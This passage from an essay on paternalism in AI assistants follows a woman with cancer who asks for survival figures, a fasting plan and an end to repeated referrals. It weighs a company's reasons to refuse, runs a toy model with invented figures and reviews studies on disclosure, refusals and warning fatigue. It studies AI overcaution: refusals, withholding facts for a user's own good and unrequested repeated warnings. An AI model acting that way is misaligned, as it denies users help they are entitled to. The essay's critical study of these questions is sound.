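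The woman who wants survival figures has more at stake than the visitor, and an assistant can answer her just as easily. Unlike passers-by, companies also invite questions. London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence* that firms marketing their products as "virtual assistants" implicitly promise to help users overcome some limitation. That makes a company more like the staff of an information desk, though an information desk can also limit what it answers. A company that said clearly beforehand that its assistant did not discuss prognosis would have invited fewer questions.

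On this basis she has a reasonable case for a moderate claim to the figures. Her case for the fasting plan is weaker, because planning a long fast is more than a five-second favour and a mistake could seriously harm her.

### The reasons a company may give

Davis and Mathison's list of acceptable reasons for declining to help is meant for doctors. Scarcity often excuses a doctor, but it is a much weaker excuse for a software company, because each answer costs the company very little. A company may limit how much each person uses its product, but that doesn't justify refusing questions about cancer in particular.

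A lack of skill is a better reason to decline. A company might doubt its assistant could plan a fast safely, given the flawed health answers that HealthDay reported. It would have less reason to hold back published survival figures if the assistant named the study and said which patients the figures described. Predicting how long this particular woman will live would be much harder.

Liability is a different reason for declining because the company would be protecting itself. In Roberts's version of the diabetes case, Karl's doctor says he must refuse the prescription because his professional association could revoke his licence. The doctor may think Karl is able to choose. If anyone is being paternalistic, it may be the people who wrote the association's rules. A company that declines for fear of damages may be in the same position, so the woman should direct her complaint at whoever made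 the company liable. If she were the only person likely to sue, the company could ask her to accept the risk in advance, although a court might not uphold the agreement.

Harm to others gives a company little reason to decline her particular request, since the fast would endanger nobody else. But the company cannot answer only her, because other people send similar messages, and some of them may not be competent.

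### Whose conscience?

Davis and Mathison disagree about how far doctors' right of conscientious objection extends. The reason for having such a right is that a doctor made to help end a life she thinks she should protect would have to live with having done so.

A company cannot suffer in that way, although the people in it can. An engineer who objected to fasting plans on religious grounds could ask for different work, and the company could agree without changing what its assistant tells anyone. A company might have a stronger claim of conscience if a small group with a shared conviction, such as a religious order offering health advice, owned and ran it. It is harder to say whose conscience would be at stake in a firm with thousands of employees and changing shareholders.

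An objection made in the name of conscience can also be paternalistic. If an owner objects to the plan because he thinks fasting would be bad for the woman, he is giving the reason that Davis and Mathison reject, though with more conviction. Shiffrin's work on contracts suggests what a real objection of conscience would look like. She defended judges who refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, arguing that a judge should not help one party exploit the other. The judge's reason concerns what she herself would be taking part in, so she doesn't have to believe that the weaker party chose badly.

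To plead conscience, a model would need convictions of its own, and Kühler's argument doesn't show that it has any. He relaxes the usual definition of paternalism so that goal-directed behaviour can replace intention, which is reasonable because the user feels the effect either way. But a plea of conscience is meant to protect the objector, so behaving as if one had a conscience is not enough. Anyone who thinks a model has real convictions would have to show that overriding them wrongs the model.

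Someone who sincerely objects to helping still has duties. New Jersey law requires nurses who decline to take part in a patient's care to say so promptly and cooperate in transferring the patient. An assistant could do something similar in two sentences, by saying that it won't write the plan and suggesting who might.

### When the company cannot tell who is competent

Doubt about capacity is the most serious of the permitted reasons. Roberts reports that Flanigan herself would keep dangerous drugs behind the counter so that pharmacists could check whether a buyer was competent. A pharmacist can see and question the buyer, whereas an assistant has only a typed message. Someone in a mental health crisis might send the same words as the woman with cancer.

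A simple model with invented figures shows how this can justify declining. Many people send the same request for a fasting plan, and a share of them, *p*, lack capacity. The plan gives each competent person a benefit of 1 and does each person without capacity an average harm of 40, because some of them will badly hurt themselves. The company can't tell the two groups apart, so it must help everyone or nobody. The average benefit per message is (1 − *p*) × 1, and the average harm is *p* × 40.

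If *p* is 2%, the benefit is 0.98 and the harm is 0.80, so the company should help. If *p* is 5%, the benefit is 0.95 and the harm is 2.00, so it should decline. The benefit and harm are equal when *p* is 1/41, or about 2.4%. A company may often be unable to tell 2% from 5%, and then it doesn't know which policy is better.

The result also depends on what the person is asking for. If the harm of giving survival figures to someone without capacity is only 5, because they distress her but don't tell her how to do anything dangerous, the break-even share rises to one in six. At 5%, the benefit would be 0.95 and the harm 0.25. The same doubt about capacity could therefore justify declining to write the plan but not withholding the figures.

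The company might also be able to do better than helping everyone or nobody. Imagine that it asks a few questions first, and that these screen out four in five of the people without capacity but also turn away one in ten competent people. For 1,000 requests for the plan, the results would be:

| Policy | Benefit to competent users | Cost to users without capacity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone, *p* = 2% | 980 | 800 | +180 |
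| Help everyone, *p* = 5% | 950 | 2,000 | −1,050 |
| Ask questions first, *p* = 5% | 855 | 400 | +455 |

Declining everyone scores zero, so in this example the questions turn a bad policy into a good one. Real questions might not work so well, because people can lie or copy each other's answers. But a company that cites doubts about capacity as its reason for declining should at least try to reduce those doubts before it turns everyone away.

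The availability of fasting plans elsewhere favours helping only if people without capacity are more likely than competent people to find them. If half of each group would find a plan anyway, the assistant's answer makes half as much difference to both groups, and the balance still favours the same choice.

In the model, the woman with cancer is only one of the people who lose a benefit when the company declines. None of the harms counted against helping are harms to her. The company is not protecting her from her own decision. She is like an honest customer who can't buy something because the shop is worried about other customers. If the company somehow learned that she was competent, its reason for declining her request would disappear.

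The company could still be paternalistic in how it sets the figures. The plan is worth 1 to a competent person by her own standards. If the company lowered that to 0.2 because it thought fasting was foolish, it would be replacing her judgement of her good with its own. Shiffrin's account also gives her some grounds for complaint, because it holds that interfering in matters a person should control can be paternalistic even when the aim is to benefit people more generally. Her complaint would be strongest if the company assumed that anyone who wants to fast must be unwell. The company would imply much less about her if it only admitted that it could not tell whether she was unwell.

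Some people would reject the model because it adds up different people's gains and losses. The 950 units in the second row go to 950 people who gain 1 each, while 50 others lose 40 each. A critic might instead compare people one at a time, and then the person who stands to lose 40 always has the stronger complaint. That would not help the woman, because it would require the company to decline even if only one person in a million lacked capacity. By the same standard, a bus service would have to stop running because a bus will eventually hit someone.

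A better objection for her is that her claim should not be weighed as just another benefit. Suppose an employer knew that 5% of his staff would drink enough on payday to end up in hospital. He could not withhold everyone's wages to protect them, even if doing so would prevent more harm than it caused, because the wages belong to the staff. If the woman had an equally firm claim to an answer, the company could not withhold it to protect strangers either. But her claim looks more like the visitor's claim to directions than the employee's claim to wages, and a serious risk to other people can outweigh such a claim. The argument from unverified capacity is therefore a good reason to decline the fasting plan if *p* is high and screening fails. It is a poor reason to withhold the survival figures unless sharing them would do far more harm than the example assumes.

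### Depending on one source, and help that stops halfway

A passer-by who refuses to direct a woman to a hospital does her little harm on a busy street, because she can ask the next person. On an empty road at night, he may be the only one who can help, and most people would say that he then has a duty to. When someone has only one person to depend on, that person can have a duty that anyone might otherwise have carried out.

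Dependence does not create a claim to help when the burden on the helper is too great. The only person in the country whose kidney matches a patient's is not obliged to donate it. Dependence strengthens a claim most when the help is important, safe and easy to give, which fairly describes the survival figures if the woman no longer has an oncologist to ask. It adds less to her claim to the fasting plan. If she has nobody else to check the plan, an error in it is more likely to hurt her, so her dependence also gives the company a reason for caution.

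It also matters how she came to depend on the assistant. She may depend on it because she lives far from a hospital. But if the company had spent months encouraging her to ask the assistant about her health, it would share responsibility for her having no one else to ask, and it could hardly reply that she should have kept up with her doctor.

A company that starts to help and then stops may do something worse than decline at the outset. Suppose the assistant plans a twelve-day fast for the woman and adjusts it each morning according to how she feels. On the ninth day, the company changes its rules and the assistant will no longer discuss fasting. Ending a long fast can be dangerous, and she had been relying on the assistant to tell her how to do it. If it had declined on the first day, she might have found a dietitian or dropped the idea. She can therefore complain that the company left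 her worse off than if it had never helped, as well as that it failed to give her something.

Murphy distinguishes the conditions for entering, continuing and ending a binding agreement. He uses the distinction to argue that a dangerous refusal fails to create an agreement, but it is also useful here. Though the company may have had no duty to start planning the fast, once it has started, it needs an acceptable way to stop. *Burke* is a legal parallel because the hospital's duty to keep feeding Burke would come from having accepted him as a patient.

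The company can give the woman an acceptable way out without helping her finish the plan. If it discovers on the ninth day that its assistant's advice is unsafe, it should stop giving that advice at once and tell her how to end the fast safely and where to get medical help. It could avoid most of the problem by telling her on the first day which parts of the fast it would help with. A request for survival figures seldom raises this difficulty, because one answer completes the help and she doesn't come to rely on anything the company might later withdraw.

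## Whether repeated warnings impose anything on the person warned

The woman with cancer also asked her assistant to stop advising her to see an oncologist. A company might reply that the advice imposes nothing on her, because she can ignore it. If so, she has no complaint however often the assistant repeats the advice.

Suppose she asks for a soup recipe and then for help with a letter to her brother, and both answers end with a paragraph urging her to see an oncologist. If she gets twenty such answers a day and each paragraph takes ten seconds to read, she loses a little over three minutes a day, which is trivial. It probably matters more to her that she is reminded of her cancer while writing about something else, and that the reminders seem to suggest she hasn't considered her illness enough. So the advice imposes something on her, though usually not much. Whether the company has a good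 enough reason for it depends largely on whether she has heard it before.

### What a repeat can still tell her

A first warning is easy to justify. The company doesn't know what the user already knows, and she may wrongly believe that no treatment could help her. She also can't sensibly ask the company not to mention an option she has never heard of.

The case for repeating the warning weakens quickly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30 of every 100 people who ask about untreated cancer don't know that treatment might help, and that each warning informs nine in ten of those who still don't know. The first warning informs 27 people, the second 2.7, and the fifth about 0.003, or roughly three people in 100,000. Almost everyone else who reads the fifth warning already knows what it says.

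Some later warnings contain new information. A new drug may become available, or her tumour may be about to grow too large to remove. She may also have forgotten by December what she read in March. An assistant that keeps no record of earlier conversations may give its tenth warning as if it were the first, but she can tell it what she has already heard.

A doctor's repeated warning can be informative in another way. If her oncologist had dropped the subject and then raised it again, she might infer that something in her latest scan worried him. She can't learn anything about her own case from the assistant's warning, because the assistant attaches the same paragraph to a soup recipe.

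### When giving reasons intrudes

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argued that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic, although philosophers usually treat it as the respectful alternative to manipulating or coercing her. This happens when the speaker offers reasons because he distrusts her agency, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in her sphere of agency (roughly, the matters that are hers to decide).

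A company that warns the woman once needn't distrust her, since it may not know what she has already heard. Once she has replied that she understands the treatment and has decided against it, the company no longer has that reason to warn her. If it still wants the assistant to repeat the warning for her own good, it presumably doubts that she understood or that she decided well. But if its lawyers want the warning under every answer, the company distrusts nobody in particular. Tsai's condition about motive is then not met, even if she takes the warning as a slight.

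Timing matters too. Someone who gives a list of arguments to a friend just starting to think about leaving her job may do thinking the friend wanted to do herself. The woman with cancer has already decided, so the repeated advice reopens a question she had settled. She can still change her mind until treatment is no longer possible, so a warning that this point was near would be well timed, even if she didn't welcome it.

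The usual reply to Tsai is that giving people reasons leaves them free to decide. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, describe the idea behind this reply, which is that a speaker who only gives reasons respects his audience's autonomy by letting them make up their own minds. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and treats persuading others as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Galley is writing about moral disagreements, but the idea also applies to medicine. A doctor who argues with a patient treats her as someone who can follow an argument, which he may fail to do if he responds to her decision with indifference.

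This defence works well for a first warning, or for an argument in which each side answers the other, but poorly for the repeated paragraph, which does not address any of the woman's replies.

The defence that reasons leave the hearer free may not even describe how repetition works. On Mitchell and Douglas's account, one person rationally persuades another if he intentionally brings her to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons, and she adopts it because she recognises those reasons. In their example, a caller urges someone to replace an insecure mobile phone. She doesn't care about security, but she decides to buy a new phone because she notices that the call sounds poor. The caller hasn't rationally persuaded her, because she didn't act on his reasons. The woman with cancer recognised the reasons for seeing an oncologist long ago and found them insufficient. If she makes an appointment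 after the fortieth reminder because she is tired of reading it, she isn't acting on those reasons either, so the defence doesn't cover that kind of influence.

Mitchell and Douglas also argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Repeated warnings could have some of the features that they think make influence wrongful. One is leading a person to give a reason more weight than it deserves. The assistant could do this by mentioning the case for treatment forty times and never mentioning her own reasons against it.

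Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with a person's inquiry to improve her beliefs. That describes a first warning fairly well. By the fifth warning, she has nothing left to learn from it, so the company can't defend the intrusion by saying it improves her understanding.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, accepts that giving reasons can be disrespectful but, unlike Tsai, holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it is "contrary to an agent's will." This explains why the woman's request matters, since the company had no reason to think the advice was against her will until she asked for silence. But the explanation can't be complete, because a waiter should tell a diner that the kitchen is on fire even if the diner doesn't want to hear it. The woman's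 wish for silence carries more weight than the diner's because she already knows what the assistant is telling her and because the decision is hers.

### Whether a sentence can invade the mind

A right to mental integrity, the proposed counterpart of bodily integrity, would protect the mind from certain kinds of interference. If people have this right, a warning could wrong the woman by invading her mind without touching her body. Bublitz (2022), in *The body of law*, points out that a right to the integrity of something mainly gives claims to non-interference, while autonomy is broader. Mental integrity is therefore a more promising basis for her request for silence than for her request for survival figures, since withholding the figures would hardly interfere with her mind.

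The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel proposed a legal right to mental self-determination in 2014. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025), they distinguished direct interventions from indirect ones. A direct intervention, such as electrical stimulation, reaches the brain without passing through the senses. An indirect one is something a person sees, hears or otherwise perceives, which includes all conscious communication. The two are usually treated differently because people have more control over what they consciously perceive, since they can question it before it changes their beliefs. Bublitz would have the right protect people only from interventions that bypass this control. He thinks a wider right would be unreasonable in a society whose members constantly communicate and cooperate.

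Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, argues for a similar right using the case of a man called Lucien. While Lucien sleeps, his housemate secretly stimulates his brain to make some gloomy dreams slightly less gloomy. Lucien never remembers the dreams, and his waking life is unchanged. The housemate has therefore not overridden a decision or disturbed Lucien's reasoning, but Douglas thinks the intervention still wronged Lucien.

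Part of the wrong is bodily, since the housemate put electrodes on Lucien's head. To test whether the wrong is entirely bodily, Douglas imagines a similar current that changes Lucien's brain just as much but doesn't affect his dreams or anything else in his mind. This seems less intrusive, although it interferes with his body about as much. Douglas concludes that a right against mental interference best explains the difference.

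He commits himself to only one clear kind of interference, altering someone's mental states by purely physical means. In his view, truthfully telling someone that rain is forecast influences her mind without interfering with it. He places threats, deception and framing in a large grey area. He thinks that admonishing a stranger for dropping litter does not wrong the stranger, even though the stranger had no chance to refuse the remark.

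A truthful sentence about cancer treatment is like the rain forecast. The woman reads, understands and rejects it. Her wish not to have read it doesn't make it interference, because Douglas's test concerns how an influence works, not whether the person wants it. Repeating the sentence doesn't change how it works, at least while she is still considering what it says.

Repeated warnings might be different if they worked by wearing the woman down. Douglas suspects that the right should also cover some influences that pass through the mind but bypass reasoning. In another version of the story, the housemate lifts the sleeping Lucien's mood by playing a buzzing sound that he associates with good news. Douglas doesn't settle how far to extend the right, because wearing perfume on a date also bypasses reasoning and seems innocent. Bublitz and Merkel proposed a right against severe interference that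 exploits existing mental weaknesses. Putting the same warning under every answer is merely tedious, but a company that saved it for the nights when the woman wrote that she was frightened might violate that right.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a different approach. As Ligthart reports, it treats even minor unwanted contact with the body as an interference with private life. A swab taken from inside the cheek without valid consent counts, although it is quick and usually painless, so the court would agree with Archard about his sleeping woman. Interference with mental integrity counts only if it has "sufficiently adverse" effects, and the court hasn't explained precisely what that means. But it has applied this protection to bullying at school and to defamation, so words can be enough. Ligthart would extend the right to any significant mental interference, and would consider whether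 the interference was direct only when deciding whether it was justified.

On that approach, one line of medical advice would fall far short of infringing the woman's mental integrity. Daily reminders to a terrified woman who had begged for silence might come closer. A user who relies on mental integrity therefore has to show that the warnings seriously affected her, whereas a patient can complain of even a harmless swab because it touches the body.

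### Asking not to know

The medical right not to know fits her request better than mental integrity does. It lets a patient decline information about her own condition, as C did when she chose not to discuss chemotherapy for her breast cancer. In *Stuart v. Camnitz* (2014), a case about an abortion law, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit described this right as part of informed consent. Drawing on professional guidance, the court wrote that free consent may sometimes include choosing not to receive relevant information and relying on the doctor's judgement instead.

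Someone who declines the result of a genetic test wants to stay ignorant of it. The woman with cancer is in a somewhat different position, because she already knows what an oncologist would recommend and wants to make the decision herself. If the right protects only a wish to stay ignorant, it doesn't help her.

On a broader and more plausible reading, the right protects a patient's control over which facts about her illness she has to face, and when. The Fourth Circuit referred to a patient's "autonomous decision about what information she wants", which doesn't limit the right to information she has never heard. This reading also explains how she can consistently ask for survival figures and for the advice to stop.

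The main worry about the right not to know is that a patient who uses it decides without knowing the relevant facts. This worry doesn't apply to her, because she heard about the treatment before she declined it. Her request for silence should therefore be easier to respect than C's, at least for the facts she has already heard. Her request doesn't obviously cover a drug that becomes available next year, which she could not have had in mind. A considerate doctor would ask whether she wants to hear about such developments.

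Doctors also have a limited power, called therapeutic privilege, to withhold or delay information that would seriously harm a patient. The Fourth Circuit noted that they should use it sparingly. A company that withholds survival figures for the woman's own good is claiming a similar power without having met her. The right not to know leaves the choice with her, so the company can't use it to justify withholding figures she has asked for.

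### On the examination table

The law in *Stuart*, which North Carolina passed over the governor's veto in 2011, went much further than a reminder. It required an ultrasound between four and seventy-two hours before an abortion. During the ultrasound, the doctor had to display the image and describe the fetus, including its dimensions and any visible limbs and organs. The woman could avert her eyes and refuse to listen, but the doctor had to keep talking. The only exception was for medical emergencies, and doctors who disobeyed could lose their licence.

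During the ultrasound, the patient would be partly undressed and lying on her back with a probe on her belly or in her vagina. *Protecting Abortion by Protecting Speech* (Rowe, 2026) reports that current radiology guidelines call for an internal ultrasound in the first trimester, when 93% of abortions occur. The ultrasound requirement therefore combined an intrusion on the patient's body with a message she might not want.

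The courts decided *Stuart* on the doctors' First Amendment right not to deliver the state's message, not on either of these. Doctors and clinics challenged the requirement before it took effect, arguing that it violated the doctors' freedom of speech and the due process rights of doctors and patients. The trial judge ruled for them on the doctors' speech and treated the due process claim as moot. The Fourth Circuit unanimously affirmed. It added that a willing listener would not have lifted the burden on the doctors, which confirms that the result didn't depend on the patient's wish for silence.

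The court still considered the patient's position, saying that judges should weigh the effect of compelled speech on its recipient, especially if she is a captive listener. The state's own expert had agreed that describing the image to a woman who wasn't listening gave her no information. The court thought the description might harm her psychologically, since she would have to cover her ears while her doctor recited facts to her. It also objected that the message came shortly before her decision, when she was most vulnerable.

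Other courts saw such laws differently. The federal appeals court that covers Texas had accepted a similar requirement because it found the disclosures truthful and not misleading. Schmidt calls the Fourth Circuit's approach "puzzling" in the subtitle of *The Constitutional Right to an Abortion Does Not Encompass the Right to Be Uninformed*. The main title's objection is to a patient's constitutional right not to know, but the Fourth Circuit didn't rely on such a right.

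*Stuart* is therefore weak legal authority for the woman with cancer, and may even help the company. If an assistant's output is speech, the company is in the doctors' position, because it decides what to say. *Stuart* would help a company that didn't want to deliver a warning written by the state, but it doesn't support a user who objects to a warning the company chose itself.

The comparison is more useful as a guide to when a warning becomes a serious imposition. The woman at her keyboard can scroll past the paragraph or close the window, and nobody sees her do it. A woman on the examination table could also have left, but she would have lost the abortion, and every other provider in North Carolina had to follow the same rule. How captive a listener is depends on how much she would lose by leaving. The user would lose little if another assistant would help her without the advice, but more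 if she depends on this one or if a law requires all of them to give the same reminder.

The fifth warning cannot inform a woman who knew its content after the first, just as the description could not inform a woman who had covered her ears. A speaker who continues in either case needs some other purpose, such as pressing her to change her mind, which North Carolina admitted was its aim.

### Asking for restraint

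Her request to stop the warnings is easier to satisfy than her request for a fasting plan. The company only has to leave something out, so it can't claim that it lacks the resources or skill. It may repeat the warning to protect itself from lawsuits, but a record that she had read it and asked not to see it again might protect the company almost as well.

C's case is the best evidence against the user's complaint about repeated warnings. MacDonald left the doctors free to keep trying to persuade C to accept dialysis, though she had plainly refused it. But he was deciding whether they could treat her, and a doctor may have a duty to give a patient some peace even when the law allows more persuasion. C's doctors could also listen to her objections and answer them, and they had a recent prognosis to discuss. An assistant that adds the same advice to a recipe is not trying to persuade the user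 in that way.

The company may still doubt that she is competent. The earlier model, with its invented figures, applies to this request too. Suppose that ending the reminders is worth 0.1 to a competent user, a tenth of what the fasting plan was worth, and does an average harm of 1 to users without capacity, because a few of them would have acted on the next reminder. Ending the reminders then breaks even when 1 in 11 users, or about 9%, lack capacity, compared with 2.4% for the plan. A company with evidence that later reminders do more good could use a higher figure for the harm, but it should have that evidence before it overrides her request.

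Her request to stop the advice therefore has more force than her request for the plan, but not clearly more than her request for the survival figures, which are also easy to provide and matter more to her. If the company keeps giving the advice, it wrongs her only slightly, unless the reminders frighten her or she has nowhere else to go.

The assistant could meet the request by agreeing not to mention the oncologist again unless something changes. If she then reported on the sixth day of a fast that she had fainted twice, it should tell her to get medical help. She had asked it to stop repeating advice she had already considered, and the fainting is new.

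## Experiments on disclosed risks, refusals and repeated warnings

A company that withholds survival figures from the woman with cancer for her own good assumes that knowing them would hurt her. It may also assume that refusing to answer her does her little harm, and that a fifth reminder about the oncologist might do some good. Researchers have tested versions of these factual assumptions, though not on people who had declined cancer treatment.

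### Whether upsetting information harms people who ask for it

The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the 2000s experts advised against testing healthy people for it, and a major reason was the emotional effect of bad news that doctors could do nothing about. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) used a trial called REVEAL to test whether the news did any harm.

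Between 2000 and 2003, researchers recruited healthy adults in Boston, Cleveland and New York who had a parent with Alzheimer's. Participants attended a 90-minute session with a genetic counsellor and later gave blood. The researchers randomly chose 111 people to learn their result and 51 not to, and measured everyone's anxiety and depression six weeks, six months and a year later.

Anxiety and depression were about the same in both groups. Anxiety averaged 4.5 on a 63-point scale among people who learned their result and 4.4 among those who did not, and depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7 on a 60-point scale. Even people who learned that they carried ε4 were not significantly more anxious or depressed than those who did not learn their result. The carriers did report more distress about the test than people who learned they were not carriers, 8.5 against 4.8 on a 75-point scale, but both averages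 were low.

An average can hide a few people whom the news hurt badly. If one in twenty of those who learned their result had become 20 points more anxious, the group's average would have risen by only one point, within the trial's margin of error. But the researchers also assessed the 13 people whose scores were high or had risen sharply: 6 of the 53 carriers, 4 of the 58 non-carriers and 3 of the 51 who had not learned their result. They mentioned troubles such as illness in the family and stress at work, and none of them blamed the test.

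Withholding the result also had drawbacks. Of the 51 people who did not learn it, eight (16%) dropped out, compared with six of the 111 (5%) who did, and some were dissatisfied at not receiving it.

The trial provides little evidence about more vulnerable people. Green and colleagues excluded anyone who scored above 20 for anxiety or 26 for depression, or who did badly on tests of thinking and reading. After the blood tests, they removed seven people for low cognitive scores and two for depression. Of the 301 people who took part in a first telephone interview, 130 chose to stop before being assigned to a group. Those who remained averaged nearly 17 years of education, and over 90% were white. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* reports that the second and third REVEAL trials also excluded people with severe anxiety or depression.

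Like the participants, the woman with cancer asked for the information. But they were healthy and were learning about a disease they might never get, while she is ill and wants to know how long she may live. They also had a counsellor, and she would read the figures alone. And everyone in the trial got some information, since even the people who did not learn their result saw the average risk for someone with an affected parent.

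Other studies found more unhappiness. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a review of 14 studies, includes one that asked 76 people how they felt after learning their APOE result. A month later, 8 of the 27 carriers felt depressed, compared with none of the 49 non-carriers. After ten months, four carriers still did. Everyone in that study learned their result, so it can't show whether the carriers would have been happier without it. A second review, *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, reports that disclosure also adversely affected how people rated their own memory and how they performed in memory tests. But carriers were more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, the kind of decision the information is supposed to help with.

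Bad news makes some people sad for a while, but among screened volunteers with a counsellor it did not cause the serious harm that experts had feared. A company that withholds survival figures to spare users distress should have some evidence that its users would suffer more than these volunteers did.

Even conclusive evidence that the figures were harmless would only remove one reason for withholding them. The woman's claim to them would still need a basis, such as the company's invitation to ask its assistant questions. Evidence of distress would not rule out a claim. A doctor who owes a patient a diagnosis still owes it if it makes her miserable, and Davis and Mathison would say that she should judge whether knowing is worth the misery.

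### The dispute over home genetic tests

American regulators had to decide whether people could buy this kind of information without seeing a doctor. In November 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the genetics company 23andMe to stop marketing its home testing service, which reported on 254 diseases and conditions. The company had not obtained the clearance that medical devices need.

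The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) was concerned with harmful medical decisions, not distress. Officials feared that a woman wrongly told she had a high genetic risk of breast cancer might have unnecessary surgery, and that patients might change their drug doses or abandon a treatment because of a false or misunderstood result. They wrote that the main purpose of the rules was "to ensure that the tests work", and that after more than five years of sales the company had not shown that its tests did.

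Participants in REVEAL received accurate results and had a counsellor to explain them, so the study doesn't rebut the FDA's objection. The FDA's doubts about accuracy also distinguish this dispute from the one over Virginia's drug prices.

The FDA later allowed some of the tests, authorising one for Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder, in February 2015 (Fortune, 2017) and risk reports on ten conditions, including late-onset Alzheimer's, in April 2017 (23andMe, 2017). Alzheimer's News Today's *FDA Approves 23andMe's $199 Genetic Tests for Risk of Late-onset Alzheimer's Disease* quotes an FDA official who cautioned that a result does not mean someone will or won't develop a disease, and mentions that some researchers and physicians were still concerned. BioNews' *FDA approves home genetic tests for 10 diseases* reports that 23andMe's chief executive, who was not a neutral source, said there had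 been "no untoward incidents" with its British service, on sale since 2014.

Kwon reports in *FDA OKs Marketing of DTC Genetic Health-Risk Tests* that the 2017 authorisation did not cover tests that might lead people to take preventive action, such as those for the BRCA genes linked to breast cancer. Customers could buy a test that might give a frightening result they could do little about, but not one that might lead them to have surgery. This fits the concern in the 2013 letter that people might act on mistaken results.

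A company could have the same concern about survival figures, but naming the study and explaining the numbers would address most of it. If the figures are right and she understands them, the FDA's reasoning gives the company little support.

The harm from withholding information can also change. When REVEAL took place, an APOE result had no medical use. Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues (2025), in *CONNECT 4 APOE*, report that testing is now common for patients considering new Alzheimer's drugs, because carriers face a higher risk of side effects. Their trial found no significant difference between giving results by telephone and by video to 598 older adults, but it did not test whether people should be told their results.

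### How people rate a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react when a chatbot declines a request. They asked 480 people in the United States to put requests to simulated chatbots and rate the replies, 3,840 in all. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine having. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might imagine being a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a particular group. The chatbot gave a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer or a full answer.

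People rated full answers highest and flat refusals lowest, especially for helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Replies that gave a reason or offered related information scored between partial answers and flat refusals.

Zheng and colleagues defined partial help as a reply in which the assistant seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never says it is declining anything. If the woman asked for survival figures, the assistant might explain only that survival depends on the type and stage of a cancer. She might then think that no better answer existed, so Manson and O'Neill's norm of honesty favours an open refusal, whatever the ratings. An assistant could also give partial help honestly, by telling her how survival varies and adding that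 it won't give figures.

The ratings are a poor guide to what users are entitled to. Participants preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious motive, and someone who wants help to offend people has no claim to it. Their opinions of how the chatbot ought to behave also depended heavily on how it had just behaved. A refusal can annoy users without violating their rights. A patient may also be delighted with a doctor who violates hers by falsely telling her that her tests were normal.

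*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on satisfaction. In the study, 599 people each evaluated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and others contained planted errors. Four of the five groups also saw refusals, either rarely or often. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong ones as less accurate. An invented survival figure might therefore please the woman more than an honest refusal, although it would serve her much worse.

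Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants did not rate the assistant's other answers as more accurate than those of an assistant that always answered, so refusing did not make it seem more careful. But when the assistant in this experiment refused, it said only that it was unable to answer, sometimes adding that the information was insufficient or conflicting. It never implied that the answer would be bad for the user. Shiffrin's account suggests that a refusal implying this would be more insulting, which a similar experiment could test.

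Both experiments measured people's reactions to replies, and the participants had little at stake. A refusal means the woman must search elsewhere or decide without the figures. To measure that burden, researchers would have to follow people facing real decisions and find out who got the answer from another source, how long it took and whether it changed what they did.

### Resistance without a felt loss of autonomy

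People may sometimes object to paternalistic software for reasons other than a perceived loss of autonomy. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about 23 everyday situations in which an AI assistant was more or less proactive. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, which in technology usually means gently steering people while leaving the choice to them. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, but did not always think this reduced their autonomy.

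Mihale-Wilson worries that people may not recognise when an assistant oversteps. If an assistant moves a dental appointment to a time its user would have chosen anyway, the user may feel she has lost nothing, though she didn't make the decision. People who resist may instead do so because they expect the assistant to make mistakes or because they dislike software that acts without asking.

Either explanation makes it hard to settle the woman's case with a survey. If people overlook real losses of autonomy, a user who says that a refusal left her autonomy intact could be mistaken. If they resist for other reasons, their resistance doesn't show that an assistant has interfered with their autonomy. The study also differs from the woman's case, because it is about assistants that do too much and hers does too little. Still, it suggests that people can object to what software does for them even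 when nobody touches them, which is some evidence that they care about more than their bodies.

### Whether people still notice a repeated warning

Assistants very often advise people to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models' answers about mental health, found this advice in 95% of replies to questions written from the viewpoint of patients and caregivers. As the earlier example illustrated with invented figures, people who have read four warnings can learn little from a fifth. Experiments on computer security warnings suggest that people may also stop reading repeated warnings.

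In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, published in 2018, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues first used a brain scanner and eye tracking to study 15 people as they looked at security warnings and other computer images over five days. The average number of times their eyes settled on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

In the second experiment, 102 students downloaded and reviewed three apps each weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to reject, such as charging purchases to their credit card or selling their browsing data. They turned down 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions at first, and 64% by the end.

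Some of the decline may have been impatience, because a student who rejected an app had to find another to finish the day's task. But the researchers varied the appearance of the warning for about half the students. These students had just as much reason to be impatient, yet they still rejected 76% of the risky apps at the end, compared with 55% among those who always saw the same design. Familiarity with the warning therefore seems to explain a good part of the decline.

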